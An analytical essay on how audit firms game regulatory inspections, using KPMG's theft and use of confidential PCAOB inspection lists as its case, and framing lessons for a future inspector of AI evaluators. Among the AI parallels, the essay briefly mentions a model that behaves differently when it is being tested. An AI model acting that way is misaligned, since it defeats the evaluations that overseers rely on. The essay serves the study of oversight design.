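# How audit firms game inspections, and how an inspector of AI evaluators could resist it

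## How audit firms are inspected and what it means to game an inspection

Every company whose shares trade publicly in the United States must have an independent accounting firm audit its financial statements each year. A supervisory body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects a sample of those audits and publishes what it finds. Good inspection results help a firm keep its clients, and a firm can get good results by auditing better or by gaming the inspection. In the order that settled its case with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), KPMG, one of the four largest firms, admitted that senior staff had obtained the inspectors' confidential list of audits to be inspected and revised audit files before the inspectors read them.

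### Audits, engagements and workpapers

Auditors test a portion of the evidence behind a company's figures rather than rechecking every transaction. They then give a written opinion on whether the financial statements are fair, in all material respects, under US accounting rules. For larger companies, they also give an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, which is the company's procedures for keeping errors out of its accounts. This description follows the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). The Center has ties to the accounting profession's main association and tends to describe the firms favorably, but its guide agrees with the PCAOB's own documents on procedure.

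An engagement is the audit of one client for one year. The engagement team keeps workpapers, also called the audit file, which record what it tested, what it found and why it reached its opinion. Auditing standards require the file to be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to work out what the team did and when, what the results were, and who reviewed the work.

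Before 2002 audit firms reviewed one another. *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group*, a speech by a PCAOB board member, sets out the case against that arrangement. From 1997 to 2002 more than 800 companies, about one in ten, had to restate their results because of accounting irregularities. Auditing fell from 70 percent of the major firms' revenue in 1977 to 30 percent in 2000, so the firms had a growing interest in keeping clients happy enough to buy consulting. Then Enron and WorldCom collapsed without any real warning from their auditors. Congress ended peer review with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the speaker had helped to pass as chief counsel of the Senate Banking Committee. The speaker was hardly neutral, but few in Congress disagreed at the time, and the Act passed the House by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0.

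The Act created the PCAOB and replaced the firms' reviews of each other with independent inspections. Only two of the Board's five members may be accountants, and most of its money comes from public companies. The SEC oversees the Board and, according to a federal notice on govinfo, appoints its members, approves its rules and budget, and hears appeals from its disciplinary cases.

### One inspection, from selection to public report

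The PCAOB's *Section 4. Inspections* requires an inspection every year for a firm that audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years for a smaller one. The inspection team first selects engagements, mostly ones the firm has recently completed, and the firm has no say in the selection. The team chooses most of them because they look likely to contain errors, which is called risk-based selection. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* lists the factors: economic trends, developments in an industry, the size of the company or a change in its size, and the record of the firm and the partner in charge. The team picks the other engagements at random so that firms cannot fully predict the choice.

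The most recent figures for KPMG come from the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026). Inspectors reviewed 64 audits. They chose 48 by risk and 12 at random, and the other 4 went to a "target team" that examines a current topic across several firms. In 2025 the team's topics included audit work that firms had sent to offshore service centers. The table adds the two previous years. "Part I.A" of the report lists the serious deficiencies, meaning cases where inspectors concluded that the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion.

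| Inspection year | Risk-based | Random | Target team | Total audits | Audits in Part I.A | Of those, chosen by risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 48 | 12 | 4 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| 2024 | 48 | 12 | 4 | 64 | 13 | 12 |
| 2023 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 58 | 15 | 11 |

The PCAOB warns that these audits are not a representative sample of the firm's work. Over the three years in the table, inspectors found a Part I.A deficiency in 31 of the 139 audits they chose by risk (22 percent) and in 5 of the 47 others (11 percent). So the headline rate probably overstates how often KPMG's audits fall short. However, the gap comes entirely from 2024 and 2025 (in 2023 the two groups did equally badly), and 47 audits is a small sample. The inspectors also read only parts of each file, usually the hardest parts.

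Random picks made up 19 percent of the KPMG audits selected for inspection in 2025. Across all annually inspected firms, the random share had risen from 15 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2019, and the Center for Audit Quality reported in 2021 that the PCAOB intended to increase it further. KPMG's numbers show no sign of a further increase, but they cover only one firm.

Next comes notice to the firm. The PCAOB tells the firm when it plans to inspect and asks for information about its engagements, its staff and its quality controls, as the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2019) explains. It names the chosen audits later, and it may do so in batches: in May 2015 KPMG had heard about fewer than half of the engagements due for inspection that year. Until then the selection list is confidential. Federal prosecutors gave the reason in a 2018 press release by the U.S. Attorney's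 Office, Southern District of New York, *5 Former KPMG Executives And PCAOB Employees Charged In Manhattan Federal Court*. The PCAOB does not want an auditor to do additional work, or alter its papers, because an inspection is coming. (The prosecution itself later failed on a legal point. The government conceded that it had not shown the Board's confidential information to be "property", and in December 2023 an appeals court sent the cases back for dismissal, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*.)

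The inspectors then review the files and interview the people who did the work. Firms must cooperate, which includes letting inspectors copy any record they ask for. But the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* acknowledges that inspectors have only the records the auditor kept and what the company has published, with no direct access to the company's managers or books. They cannot, for example, visit a warehouse to check the audit team's inventory count. They may speak to the chair of the company's audit committee, the group of directors that hires and oversees the auditor, but they mostly judge an audit by its file and what the audit team tells them.

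This makes the first meeting between the inspectors and the audit team important. According to the SEC, KPMG urged staff in internal training materials to have the "best first answer" ready for that meeting. The firm's national office believed that the quality of those answers significantly affected whether inspectors found a deficiency.

If the inspectors suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and may look at more documents. If they still suspect one, they describe it in a written comment form, and the firm may reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether the matter belongs in the report. One of KPMG's eight reported cases from 2025 involved a company that had used an outside specialist to estimate the fair value of certain assets. KPMG's team read the specialist's memorandum and compared some of the assumptions with the company's valuation policy, but did not otherwise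 evaluate whether the significant assumptions were reasonable.

The firm sees a draft of the report and has at least 30 days to respond. The Board can adopt the draft, revise it or send the inspectors back for more work, and a majority vote makes it final. The firm may still ask the SEC to review the findings before publication. The public version labels the companies "Issuer A", "Issuer B" and so on. It also leaves out criticisms of the firm's quality controls, which the Board publishes only if the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. KPMG's 2025 inspection mostly covered accounts for years ending in 2024, but the report is dated May 21, 2026, and the PCAOB did not release it until that August.

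The inspection program may soon change. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, has outlined plans to revamp it (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

### Why firms care about the deficiency rate

Readers of these reports tend to look first at the share of inspected audits that ended up in Part I.A. For KPMG in 2025, that was 8 out of 64, or 13 percent. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), calls this share the most widely used measure of how a firm did.

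The PCAOB discourages this use. It cautions that results may not be comparable between firms or years, and that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. (None of KPMG's eight cases in 2025 led to a finding that the audit opinion was incorrect.) Yet since July 2023 the PCAOB has posted deficiency rates on its website, partly for the benefit of audit committees. Its staff interviewed 272 committee chairs for *2024 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2025), and most said they review the latest inspection report on their auditor when deciding whether to reappoint it. Chairs who were thinking of changing firms found the reports particularly important.

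Auditors also face pressure inside their firms. Edward Nusbaum, then chief executive of Grant Thornton, another large audit firm, said in a 2009 interview that inspections "impact people's compensation, they impact people's careers". The PCAOB board member quoted him with approval. The SEC also watches the deficiency rate. In the 2013 inspections, 23 of 50 KPMG audits (46 percent) had deficiencies, up from 34 percent the year before, and the SEC's chief accountant's office was highly critical. The KPMG staff who later sought the inspectors' lists were trying to lower that rate.

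Deficiency rates have since fallen sharply. The combined rate for the four largest firms was 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, reports that the Board's staff saw continued improvement in 2025 across a broad range of firms. The CLS Blue Sky Blog author doubts that better auditing explains all of the latest drop, and suspects that the Board, whose membership the SEC has almost entirely replaced, may have grown lenient or removed findings that its inspectors had proposed. The author admits this is speculation about a process that the law keeps confidential. An outsider who sees only the rate cannot tell whether audits have improved, inspectors have become more lenient, or firms have learned to game inspections.

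### What counts as gaming

Gaming an inspection means acting to improve its result without improving the work that the inspection is meant to represent.

The last part of that definition needs care, because the PCAOB says its sample is not statistically representative. An inspection still represents more than the pages inspectors read. It represents the selected audit as it was on the day the firm signed its opinion, since a Part I.A finding concerns the evidence the firm had at that time. It also loosely represents the firm's ordinary work. An audit committee chair who reads about Issuers A to H mostly wants to know about the audit of their own company, which is probably not one of them.

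Suppose a team signs its opinion in February, learns in March that inspectors will open its file, notices that nobody tested a control over inventory, and tests it then. The extra work is real and might even catch an error, but investors relied on an opinion issued without it. If the file makes the test look like part of the original audit, the team is gaming the inspection, because the inspectors will judge a more complete audit than the one that supported the opinion.

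Gaming is less obvious when the firm learns of the selection while the audit is still under way and sends in its best specialists. The company gets a better audit and a sounder opinion. But the firm's other clients don't benefit, and the published rate now reflects audits that the firm knew would be checked. This is also gaming, because it misleads everyone who uses the rate to judge the rest of the firm's work.

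A useful test for honest improvement is whether the firm would have done the same thing without knowing which audits the inspectors would pick. Retraining everyone who audits inventory passes this test, and so do the changes in firm policy that Nusbaum credited to inspections. Inspections are largely meant to change how auditors behave. Prosecutors drew roughly this line in the KPMG case. They said the firm was trying to improve its results, partly by hiring former PCAOB staff, and that its efforts "were not limited to legitimate means". The test does not settle every case. A nervous auditor who rehearses a first answer may explain sound work better or may talk an inspector out of a sound objection, and it can be hard to tell which.

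Firms have gamed inspections by three main methods, all of which the SEC found at KPMG. The most direct is to find out which audits the inspectors will review, so that the firm can prepare those and leave the rest alone. Another is to alter the file of a selected audit before inspectors read it; auditing standards set a deadline for completing the file to limit this. The third is to cheat on the exams that are meant to show that staff understand accounting rules and ethics. PCAOB inspectors do not observe those exams, but they assess whether a firm's quality controls give reasonable assurance that its staff will meet professional standards, and cheating weakens that assurance.

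### The corresponding roles in AI

The parties in an audit have counterparts in AI testing. An AI developer, which builds the systems, corresponds to the company being audited. An AI evaluator tests the developer's systems or safety practices and reports on them, as an audit firm reports on a company's accounts. An AI assurance inspector would check the evaluator's work, as the PCAOB checks the audit firm's. The counterpart of an audit's workpapers is the evaluation record, which consists of the prompts, model versions, settings, transcripts, scores and notes behind the evaluator's report. The inspector would be inspecting the evaluator, so the gaming that matters here is the evaluator's. A developer that misleads its evaluator, or a model that behaves differently when tested, is a separate problem, as is a company that lies to its auditors.

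## How KPMG obtained and used the PCAOB's inspection lists

KPMG's deficiency rate rose from 46 percent in the 2013 inspections to 54 percent in 2014, according to *Ex-KPMG Partner’s Fraud Trial*, a series of reports by the accounting news site Going Concern. In December 2014 the PCAOB's board rebuked KPMG's leaders at a meeting that Thomas Whittle, the partner responsible for inspections, later remembered as "sort of a punch in the gut". Whittle's plan to improve KPMG's inspection results included hiring one of the PCAOB's inspectors.

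Six people matter most in what followed. All but Wada worked in KPMG's National Office, which is responsible for the firm's quality controls.

| Person | At the PCAOB | At KPMG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| David Middendorf | – | Head of the National Office |
| Thomas Whittle | – | Partner in charge of inspections, under Middendorf |
| David Britt | – | Partner and co-leader of the banking group |
| Brian Sweet | Associate director on the KPMG inspection team, until April 2015 | Partner in the inspections group from May 2015, under Whittle |
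| Cynthia Holder | Inspections leader, until August 2015 | Executive director from August 2015, under Sweet |
| Jeffrey Wada | Inspections leader, until February 2017 | Never worked there, but wanted to |

The evidence varies in strength. KPMG admitted the facts in the SEC's 2019 order, but its admissions do not bind the individuals involved. Much of the detail comes from the 2019 trial of Middendorf and Wada, where Sweet and Whittle testified for the prosecution after pleading guilty. The fullest account of that testimony is *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that considers the PCAOB far too close to the firms it regulates.

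### Sweet's files and the 2015 list

The move to KPMG more than doubled Sweet's pay, from about $240,000 to $525,000. Shortly before leaving the PCAOB, he copied confidential files he thought might be useful in his new job from an internal database to his office computer. On his last day he transferred them to a personal hard drive, and he took paper documents too. The SEC found that he left with inspection manuals, draft comment forms and the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB intended to inspect in 2015. He also had the planned focus areas for each audit and all the criteria the PCAOB had used to choose the audits.

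Sweet's new colleagues began asking him about PCAOB inspections over lunch on his first day at KPMG, May 4, 2015. He testified that they asked whether the PCAOB would inspect the audit of Stonegate Mortgage, and that he indirectly confirmed it. Middendorf then asked whether some time the PCAOB had reserved in San Francisco was for Wells Fargo. Sweet recalled shrugging and answering, "Well, could it be anyone else?" He said Middendorf slapped the table and replied, "I knew it." Sweet told the jury that he had avoided a direct yes because it would have clearly violated the PCAOB's ethics code.

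Sweet and Middendorf gave different accounts of whether Middendorf had pressured Sweet, and each had obvious reasons to favor his own. Sweet said Middendorf told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Middendorf, testifying in his own defense, said he had asked Sweet to share only what he was allowed to share, and did not feel he had pressured him.

Events at the end of that week are harder to dispute because there are emails. Sweet and Whittle agreed that Whittle came to Sweet's office one evening and they discussed the list. Sweet said he handed over a partial paper copy that night, while Whittle said he balked at first and wanted to check with Middendorf. The SEC found that Whittle asked for the list at Middendorf's direction. The next morning Whittle emailed Sweet to have an assistant scan "the banking selection list". Sweet sent the complete list, including the companies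 that were not banks, and asked for discretion. Whittle forwarded it to Middendorf the same day and wrote, "Obviously, very sensitive. We will not be broadcasting this."

KPMG had little chance to use this list to rewrite audit files, because it had already locked the files for all but two of the audits. The SEC found no sign that anyone changed a file because of the leak. Whittle instead had Sweet tell certain partners why the PCAOB had picked their audits, so that they could tailor their answers to the inspectors' concerns. For instance, a partner who knew the reason was a jump in a client's risky loans could prepare to explain how the team had tested them. Middendorf and Whittle also assigned Sweet to one large audit to help the team prepare for its inspection. In June, Britt asked Sweet for the "last 3 Bank names".

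### The selection criteria and the hiring of Holder

Whittle warned Sweet early on that Sweet was most valuable to KPMG on the day he arrived, because his knowledge would go out of date. The 2015 list would be useless within a year. The criteria used to compile it would probably last longer, and KPMG already had a use for them.

In April 2015, before Sweet arrived, KPMG hired an outside consultant to help predict which audits the PCAOB would inspect in 2016. Sweet recalled that in June Middendorf and Whittle told him to share everything he knew about how the PCAOB chose audits to inspect, and he took this to include the stolen files. He gave information on the selection criteria to a director in the National Office, who passed it to the consultant. In September he spoke to the consultant directly and also described how the inspections group used confidential information from other parts of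 the PCAOB and from the SEC. He then told Middendorf and Whittle that he had spent a good deal of time "trying to guide their modeling efforts".

The SEC did not report how accurate the model was, so it is hard to say how much the criteria helped KPMG. But a model that used the PCAOB's own criteria could have done lasting damage, because the PCAOB can replace a leaked list by picking other audits, but if it uses the same criteria, a firm that knows them can guess which audits are on the new list.

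Sweet also shared confidential PCAOB files to help KPMG win business. In April 2016, a KPMG partner was preparing a pitch to audit a Spanish bank, which was a high priority for the firm. Sweet sent the partner PCAOB comment forms showing where another Spanish bank's auditor had fallen short, and wrote, "I hope this helps!"

Sweet had meanwhile been pressing Whittle to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, who was still an inspections leader at the PCAOB. On May 12, 2015, eight days into his new job, Sweet asked her for a confidential document containing comments he had written about KPMG's audits. His KPMG colleagues were about to give the PCAOB a presentation on the causes of the firm's audit deficiencies. Holder sent the document the same day from a personal account, with the subject line "Anonymous Email" and only a smiley face in the body. In June she told Sweet that the PCAOB had cancelled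 one of its planned KPMG inspections and would not replace it, and he immediately told Whittle.

Sweet also testified that Holder called him while she was inspecting a KPMG audit and considering whether to cite a possible problem. He said he advised her not to, and she agreed. If that is true, a KPMG partner helped decide what an inspector would cite at his own firm, which goes well beyond leaking. When it announced the charges in 2018, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that Holder had kept working on KPMG inspections while seeking a job there, in violation of PCAOB rules. KPMG made her an offer in July, and she started in August. According to Sweet, she brought confidential records with her, as he had.

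KPMG was recruiting other PCAOB staff too, and Sweet put the total at 10 or more. People often moved between the PCAOB and the big audit firms. In November 2019, POGO found more than 340 people on LinkedIn who worked at the PCAOB and had previously worked for one of the four largest firms. The PCAOB had budgeted for a staff of 838 that year. More than 160 people had moved from the PCAOB to one of those firms. An audit inspector needs staff who understand auditing, and few places outside the big firms train them, so some of this movement is hard to avoid. But it let many inspectors see the firms they inspected as possible future employers.

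KPMG partners also met privately with Jay Hanson, one of the two accountants on the PCAOB's board, before their formal meetings with the full board, once at a wine bar in a Washington airport. Middendorf testified that Hanson handed over draft agendas. Hanson recalled using his own copy of a draft at one meeting, denied breaking the ethics code, and said he had offered such conversations to every firm. Prosecutors charged nobody over these contacts, and the agendas were not lists of audits selected for inspection. The contacts may help explain why Middendorf told the jury that he thought he had been "stretching the limits in a gray area".

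### Why bank audits mattered most

The 2016 leak mostly concerned banks, and KPMG most wanted to protect its audits of their allowance for loan and lease losses. This is the amount a bank subtracts from the value of its loans because some borrowers will not repay. Managers estimate it, and they may be tempted to estimate low because every dollar added to the allowance comes out of profit. Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion and sets aside 1 percent, or $100 million. If the right figure was 1.5 percent, the bank has overstated its pre-tax profit by $50 million.

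An auditor cannot check such an estimate against an invoice. The team has to test the data behind it, judge whether the assumptions are reasonable and explain in the file why it was satisfied. This gives inspectors a lot to criticize, and it also makes the file unusually easy to improve afterwards, since a few paragraphs of better explanation can make thin work look careful.

KPMG gave TierOne, a bank holding company, a clean audit opinion in March 2009. The SEC later accused former TierOne executives of hiding millions of dollars in loan losses during the financial crisis. In August 2016 the SEC also sanctioned two KPMG auditors, more harshly than its own enforcement lawyers had asked, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Levies Harsh Sanctions Against Former KPMG Auditors*.

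As its deficiencies mounted from 2013, KPMG had set up "monitoring programs" in which the National Office worked with audit teams and reviewed their files. One covered the loan-loss allowance at certain banking clients. KPMG expanded it in 2015, after the PCAOB found many deficiencies in this area, and presented it as proof that the firm took audit quality seriously. By 2016 the program included 35 bank audits. The program was legitimate and may have done some good, but it also gave KPMG a strong reason to want good results from the banks in it and a ready excuse to look at their files.

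### The call of March 28, 2016

In early February 2016, staff from the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant met Middendorf and other KPMG leaders. The SEC staff had serious concerns about the firm's audits and questioned whether KPMG was doing enough to address them. A month later, Jeffrey Wada of the PCAOB learned that he had not been promoted and told a colleague that the organization had "screwed" him.

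On March 28 Wada called Holder, who was a friend, and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Eleven were banks or other financial companies. The SEC thought Wada had chosen names that would help Holder, whose job at KPMG included advising bank audit teams, and had probably mistaken the other two companies for banks. Holder told Sweet, who immediately told Middendorf, Whittle and Britt and made clear that the names came from a former colleague at the PCAOB.

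Wada was assigned to another firm's inspections at the time, not KPMG's. Sweet testified that, according to Holder, Wada had opened the KPMG team's schedule in the PCAOB's inspection system. If this secondhand account is right, the PCAOB was letting inspectors look up the targets of teams they did not belong to, and Sweet's departure with the 2015 list would not have been the only weak point.

The date of the call made this list more useful than the one from 2015. KPMG had already issued its opinions on all 13 clients. Under the standard then in force, a firm had to finish its audit work before releasing the report, and then had up to 45 days to assemble the final file. A team that released its report on February 29, for example, had until April 14. On March 28, the date of the call, it would still have had 17 days to edit the file and could have passed the changes off as routine assembly.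 After that, KPMG would lock the file and allow changes only in special circumstances.

Middendorf said they should use the list to protect KPMG from more criticism by its regulators. Seven of the 13 clients were banks in the loan-loss monitoring program, and the group agreed that Sweet would lead a new review of those seven files. Middendorf, Whittle and Britt would deal with the other six. Nobody was to reveal that the firm had confidential information. Sweet remembered Whittle saying that they had to maintain a "circle of trust", in which only the people in the room would know the real reason for the reviews.

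Britt gave the others a reason that day. He emailed the partners in charge of all 35 audits in the monitoring program, telling them that the National Office needed more information from their files to finish the program and report its results. He included the other 28 as cover, because if he had written only to the seven, they might have talked to each other and wondered what they had in common. For another client, Britt asked a former National Office colleague who was now on the audit team to carry out what he called a "stealth" review.

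Over the next few weeks Sweet, Holder and others from the National Office reviewed the seven files and proposed revisions, and the audit teams decided which to accept. Some of the changes went beyond wording. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former KPMG Executive Sentenced For Scheme To Steal Confidential PCAOB Information* (2019), some of the reviews found deficiencies or led to audit work that nobody had done during the audit.

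Sweet described one case in which the review found problems so serious that KPMG changed the conclusion of its audit. He said that the firm deterred the PCAOB from inspecting that audit by flagging the problems first. The corrected conclusion presumably helped the company's investors. But KPMG took a second look only because it knew that inspectors were coming, and an audit with very serious problems dropped out of the sample meant to reveal them.

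The 2016 inspections produced no comments on the general loan-loss allowance, but the PCAOB later found deficiencies in that area when it inspected other banks as replacements. In a presentation prepared for the PCAOB, KPMG called its results "terrific" and credited its internal quality controls. Whittle was pleased but worried. He testified that, without the same information the following year, deficiencies could return that "would be difficult to explain".

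### The 2017 lists and the partner who spoke up

In early January 2017, Wada again supplied the information, giving Holder a preliminary list of that year's targets. On January 9, Holder and Sweet briefed Whittle. Sweet warned the partners in charge of two of the audits. Middendorf and Whittle assigned extra National Office staff to two audits that were still under way, one of which Middendorf was responsible for reviewing.

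Shortly after midnight that night, Wada emailed Holder his résumé. He wrote, "I am now trying to sell myself to KPMG," and complained at length that the PCAOB had not promoted him. He offered, as possible references, KPMG auditors whose work he had inspected.

In early February he texted Holder that he had "the grocery list", with everything she would need for the year. According to the indictment, he read her 47 stock ticker symbols in a 48-minute call, and Holder understood them to be the final selection. He also gave her the focus areas for the banks and the PCAOB's list of KPMG partners with poor performance evaluations. When Sweet asked what they should do with it all, Middendorf replied, "this is information that's too good not to use".

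This list was potentially the most valuable, because the audits on it were still in progress and KPMG had not yet given its opinions. It could put its best people on the chosen clients and strengthen the audits openly, with no deadline for tidying files. But to do that, it had to alert the teams. In 2016 KPMG had used a false story about a monitoring program, but now Sweet was telling partners that inspectors were coming.

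Whittle told Sweet to be careful how he put it. But one of the partners Sweet spoke to suspected that KPMG had obtained confidential information and reported the conversation to her supervisor on February 6. Going Concern, citing the legal news service Law360, identified her as Diana Kunz of the Chicago office. By February 13 the matter had reached KPMG's general counsel. The firm reported it to the PCAOB and opened an investigation before anyone could change the relevant files.

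Jurors heard two accounts of how this ended. Whittle testified that Middendorf was furious to learn that Sweet was telling partners about their inspections, and ordered him to stop. Middendorf's lawyer claimed that Middendorf himself reported Sweet's misconduct once he learned its extent. Middendorf may have said something to KPMG's lawyers at some point, but the SEC traced the report to the partner's suspicions, and KPMG admitted this.

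Nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that the PCAOB had noticed anything in the 21 months since Sweet's first lunch. Several people at KPMG had known about the leaks or had reason to ask about them. At the end of the trial, both the prosecution and the defense pointed out that others at the firm had failed to blow the whistle, according to Law360's *USA v. Middendorf et al*. The PCAOB later concluded that Scott Marcello, the head of KPMG's US audit practice, had learned of the leaks in both 2016 and 2017 and had failed to take appropriate and immediate steps, as quoted in POGO's *Financial Regulator Flexes Its Weakness*.

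Sweet and Holder tried to hide what they had done. Holder, a former FBI agent, suggested using disposable phones, according to Sweet, and they discussed using a picture of a college football team on Instagram as a signal to join a conference call. After a KPMG lawyer questioned him, Sweet burned some of the evidence in his backyard barbecue. Prosecutors also alleged that he gave KPMG's lawyers a falsified version of the 2017 list. This damages his credibility as a witness and is a reason to rely on the emails and KPMG's admissions where they exist.

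### The penalties

By April 2017 KPMG had fired Middendorf, Whittle, Britt, Sweet, Holder and Marcello. In June 2019 the SEC fined the firm $50 million for misusing PCAOB data and for widespread cheating on internal training exams. Steven Peikin, a director of enforcement, called the scale and gravity of the misconduct "frankly, astonishing" in the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

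The SEC found that KPMG had willfully violated a PCAOB rule that requires auditors to act with integrity. It ordered the firm to review its ethics controls, pay for an independent consultant to check them, and give every auditor at least 12 hours of ethics training a year. It also credited KPMG for reporting its own misconduct. KPMG admitted the facts, although audit firms normally settle with the SEC without admitting or denying anything.

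Marcello's case was not settled until April 2022. The PCAOB (2022) censured him and fined him $100,000 for failing to supervise his staff, at the time its largest penalty against an individual in a settled case. The fine was less than a fifth of what KPMG had agreed to pay Sweet. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-KPMG Audit Leader Sanctioned Over Inspections Scandal* (2022) reports that Marcello neither admitted nor denied the charges.

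KPMG also seems to have changed how it hires. A spokesman told POGO that the firm does not recruit directly from its regulators, or directly hire anyone who worked on KPMG matters as a regulator. He would not say when or why it adopted this approach.

### The convictions and their reversal

Prosecutors charged all six in January 2018. Sweet pleaded guilty that month, Holder and Whittle pleaded guilty in October, and Britt was convicted in 2020. Middendorf and Wada went to trial in February 2019. After four weeks, the jury convicted both of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the United States, according to *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2019). The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. Both stayed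 free on bail while they appealed.

The acquittal mattered because each of the remaining counts required prosecutors to show that the scheme aimed to obtain "property". Taking the PCAOB's secrets met that requirement only if the secrets legally counted as property. The defendants had argued before trial that the secrets were not property, but the judge ruled against them in July 2018. He reasoned that the inspection lists were "something of value" because the PCAOB had invested time and resources in making them.

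Higher courts then narrowed the meaning of "property". In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court distinguished a government's interests as a property owner from its use of regulatory power. In December 2022, a divided panel of the appeals court in New York applied this distinction in *United States v. Blaszczak*, a case about leaks from the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program. The panel held that the agency's confidential information about upcoming rules was not property, as Dechert's *Don't Trade on Me* (2023) explains.

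Prosecutors accepted the close parallel with inspection lists. In a July 2023 motion attached to the *Motion Information Statement*, a standard form of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, they conceded that a list of planned inspections had value to the PCAOB only in the exercise of regulatory power. The PCAOB had spent time and money on the lists, but the scheme had not targeted either. The prosecutors therefore conceded that the trial evidence did not prove an essential part of the crime.

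The appeals court sent the two cases back for dismissal that December. Wada's lawyer said his client "committed no crime, and should never have been prosecuted" (Rollins, 2023, *2nd Circ. Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex-KPMG Exec*). In January 2024 the trial court threw out Britt's conviction because it found that prosecutors had offered no proof of one element of wire fraud. Sweet's and Whittle's convictions were also vacated.

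Holder was the last to have her convictions vacated, in March 2024, after she had served her eight months in prison. She had also pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the SEC, a charge that did not depend on property and that the *Blaszczak* ruling did not affect. The judge vacated that conviction too, because Middendorf and Wada had been acquitted of the same charge and he thought it unjust to leave her worse off than them "simply because she pleaded guilty", according to Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

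So nobody now has a criminal conviction for the scheme. The courts decided only that wire fraud was the wrong charge, not that the leaks never happened or were harmless. KPMG's admissions and its $50 million penalty rested on professional standards, so they did not depend on whether the leaks were wire fraud.

In the SEC's separate case against the individuals, Holder settled in 2019, and Whittle and Britt settled in 2021. The SEC had suspended the remaining two, Middendorf and Wada, in January 2020, and it later dismissed what remained of the case, according to the docket in the SEC's *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-18346*. The reason was probably a confidentiality lapse at the SEC, which dropped 42 enforcement cases after disclosing that its staff had improperly gained access to restricted records. Compliance Week's *All Jeffrey Wada articles* includes a report on those dismissals.

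## What the leak did to KPMG's inspection results

KPMG admitted that its secret review of audit files in 2016 substantially improved its inspection results. It is harder to say how much the review helped, or whether outsiders could have noticed. The PCAOB accidentally collected useful evidence on both points when it inspected one group of bank audits that KPMG had secretly prepared and then, after the leak came out, a second group that KPMG had not prepared.

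### Seven prepared banks and ten replacements

The inspectors made no comments on the general loan-loss allowance at the seven banks whose files Sweet's team had reviewed. They marked two of those audits as "positive quality events", which the SEC describes as audits so successful that the PCAOB wanted to understand why.

The PCAOB never published those results, because KPMG reported the leak first. The PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks to replace the ones KPMG had known about, and found deficiencies in how KPMG had audited the allowance at six.

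The contrast between 0 out of 7 and 6 out of 10 is large, but with so few banks it could be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of such a lopsided split if the preparation made no difference. Suppose that six of the 17 audits were bound to fail on the allowance, whichever group they were in. There are 12,376 ways to choose six banks out of 17, and in only 210 of them do all six come from the ten replacements. The probability is therefore 210/12,376, which is about 0.017 or 1 in 59. (This is the one-sided figure, which counts only results that favor the prepared banks. Including equally unlikely results in the other direction raises it to about 0.035.)

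The calculation depends on some assumptions about the data. Sweet testified that the PCAOB skipped one audit after KPMG flagged its problems. If that was one of the seven, the comparison is 0 out of 6 and the probability rises to 0.026. The original and replacement results may also cover slightly different parts of the allowance. Banks usually estimate one part loan by loan, for large loans already in trouble, and a general part for the remaining loans as a group. The SEC wrote that the original inspections produced no comments on the general part, but it described the replacement findings as concerning the whole allowance. If two of the six replacement findings did not concern the general part, the probability would be about 0.09, which is weak evidence.

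The PCAOB also did not choose the replacements at random, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Inspectors usually start with the audits that look riskiest, so the replacements may have looked safer than the banks they replaced, which would make six failures more striking. But the inspectors knew by then that KPMG had deceived them, so they may have read the new files more critically.

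All seven prepared banks also belonged to KPMG's monitoring program for loan-loss audits, which had been giving audit teams legitimate help. The SEC did not report how many of the replacements belonged to it. Some of the gap between the groups might therefore reflect honest work. Whittle apparently doubted that the program would be enough, since he worried that deficiencies would return if KPMG did not get the next year's list.

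KPMG's recent record offers a rough check that does not rely on the ten replacements. From 2023 to 2025, PCAOB inspectors reviewed the allowance for credit losses in 22 KPMG audits and found deficiencies in 7, or 32 percent. At that rate, seven audits in a row would have no such deficiencies about 7 percent of the time. The accounting rules and the banks have changed since 2016, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests the replacements may exaggerate the effect somewhat.

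The leak probably removed several deficiencies. If the audits of the seven banks had been deficient at the same rate as the replacements, about four of them would have had a deficiency. KPMG's inspections in those years covered about 50 audits, so four deficient audits would have raised its overall deficiency rate by up to 8 percentage points. The increase may have been smaller because some of those audits may have had other deficiencies anyway.

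### Why the published rates do not show it

Going Concern compiled KPMG's deficiency rates, mostly from figures in Compliance Week. The last column of the table adds what KPMG knew in advance.

| Inspection year | Deficiency rate | KPMG's advance knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 34% | None known |
| 2013 | 46% | None known |
| 2014 | 54% | None known |
| 2015 | 38% | Full list, after it had locked almost all the files |
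| 2016 | 43% | 13 names, while it could still edit the files |
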